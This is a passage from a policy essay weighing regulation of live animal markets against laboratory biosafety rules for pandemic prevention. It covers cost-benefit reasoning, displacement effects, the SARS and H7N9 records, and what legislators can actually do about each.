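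This criticism changes the result a great deal. With 1918 included, the measures need to prevent at most 5 percent of the deaths to be worth their cost, but without it they might need to prevent up to half. Leaving out the worst pandemic isn't a neutral choice either, because pandemic deaths have a heavy tail. A better objection is that nobody has traced the 1918 virus or HIV to a live animal market, so those deaths are weak evidence of what market rules would prevent.

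### Comparing markets with laboratories

| | Live animal markets | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Documented harm | SARS in 2002–2003; H7N9 from 2013 | SARS escapes in 2003 and 2004; a disputed role in the 1977 influenza |
| Cheap partial remedy | Cleaning and rest days, with some measured effect | Accident reports and sample checks, with little data on their effect |
| Displacement | Evidence from the H7N9 closures | Plausible, but hardly measured |
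| Main cost of a strict rule | Income, and food if it covers poultry | Research that might save lives in a natural pandemic |

Markets have a worse safety record than laboratories. The trade in live animals probably started the SARS epidemic, whereas known laboratory escapes of the same virus infected only a few people. This doesn't prove that markets are more likely to cause the next pandemic, because a laboratory can hold a virus more dangerous than any found at a market, and rare disasters can easily be absent from a short record.

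Partial remedies are probably cheaper for laboratories. There are far fewer laboratories than markets, and many depend on government money, so officials can demand accident reports without sending inspectors to thousands of stalls. Displacement is a bigger problem for markets, because a trader can load chickens onto a truck and sell them in another province the next day. After the Huanan market closed, some of its stallholders moved to Wuhan's suburbs (The Star's *While animal origin of Covid-19 remains a mystery* (2023)). Moving a high-containment laboratory takes years and a lot of money, though a funder can support similar work in an existing laboratory abroad.

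A ban on selling live wild mammals fits Gardiner's conditions for extreme caution better than a ban on gain-of-function research does. If the mammal ban turns out to be unnecessary, some farmers and traders will have lost their income, which is serious but tolerable if they are compensated.

Someone at even odds should therefore hold both activities to the same standard but shouldn't expect equally strict rules. COVID-19 counts about equally against each, so differences between the rules come from the other evidence. For markets, that evidence supports permanently banning the sale of live wild mammals, including farmed ones, where people have other food and income. For poultry, it supports routine hygiene rules, with market closures and shipment controls during outbreaks. For laboratories, it supports better reporting and containment for everyone, and a ban only on the few experiments that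 combine grave danger with little benefit.

Legislators also have different powers over laboratories and markets. The United States Congress can set conditions for the laboratories it funds, but it can't close a market in Guangzhou. It can restrict imports of live wild animals, or help pay for inspections and compensation in countries that want to reduce the trade.
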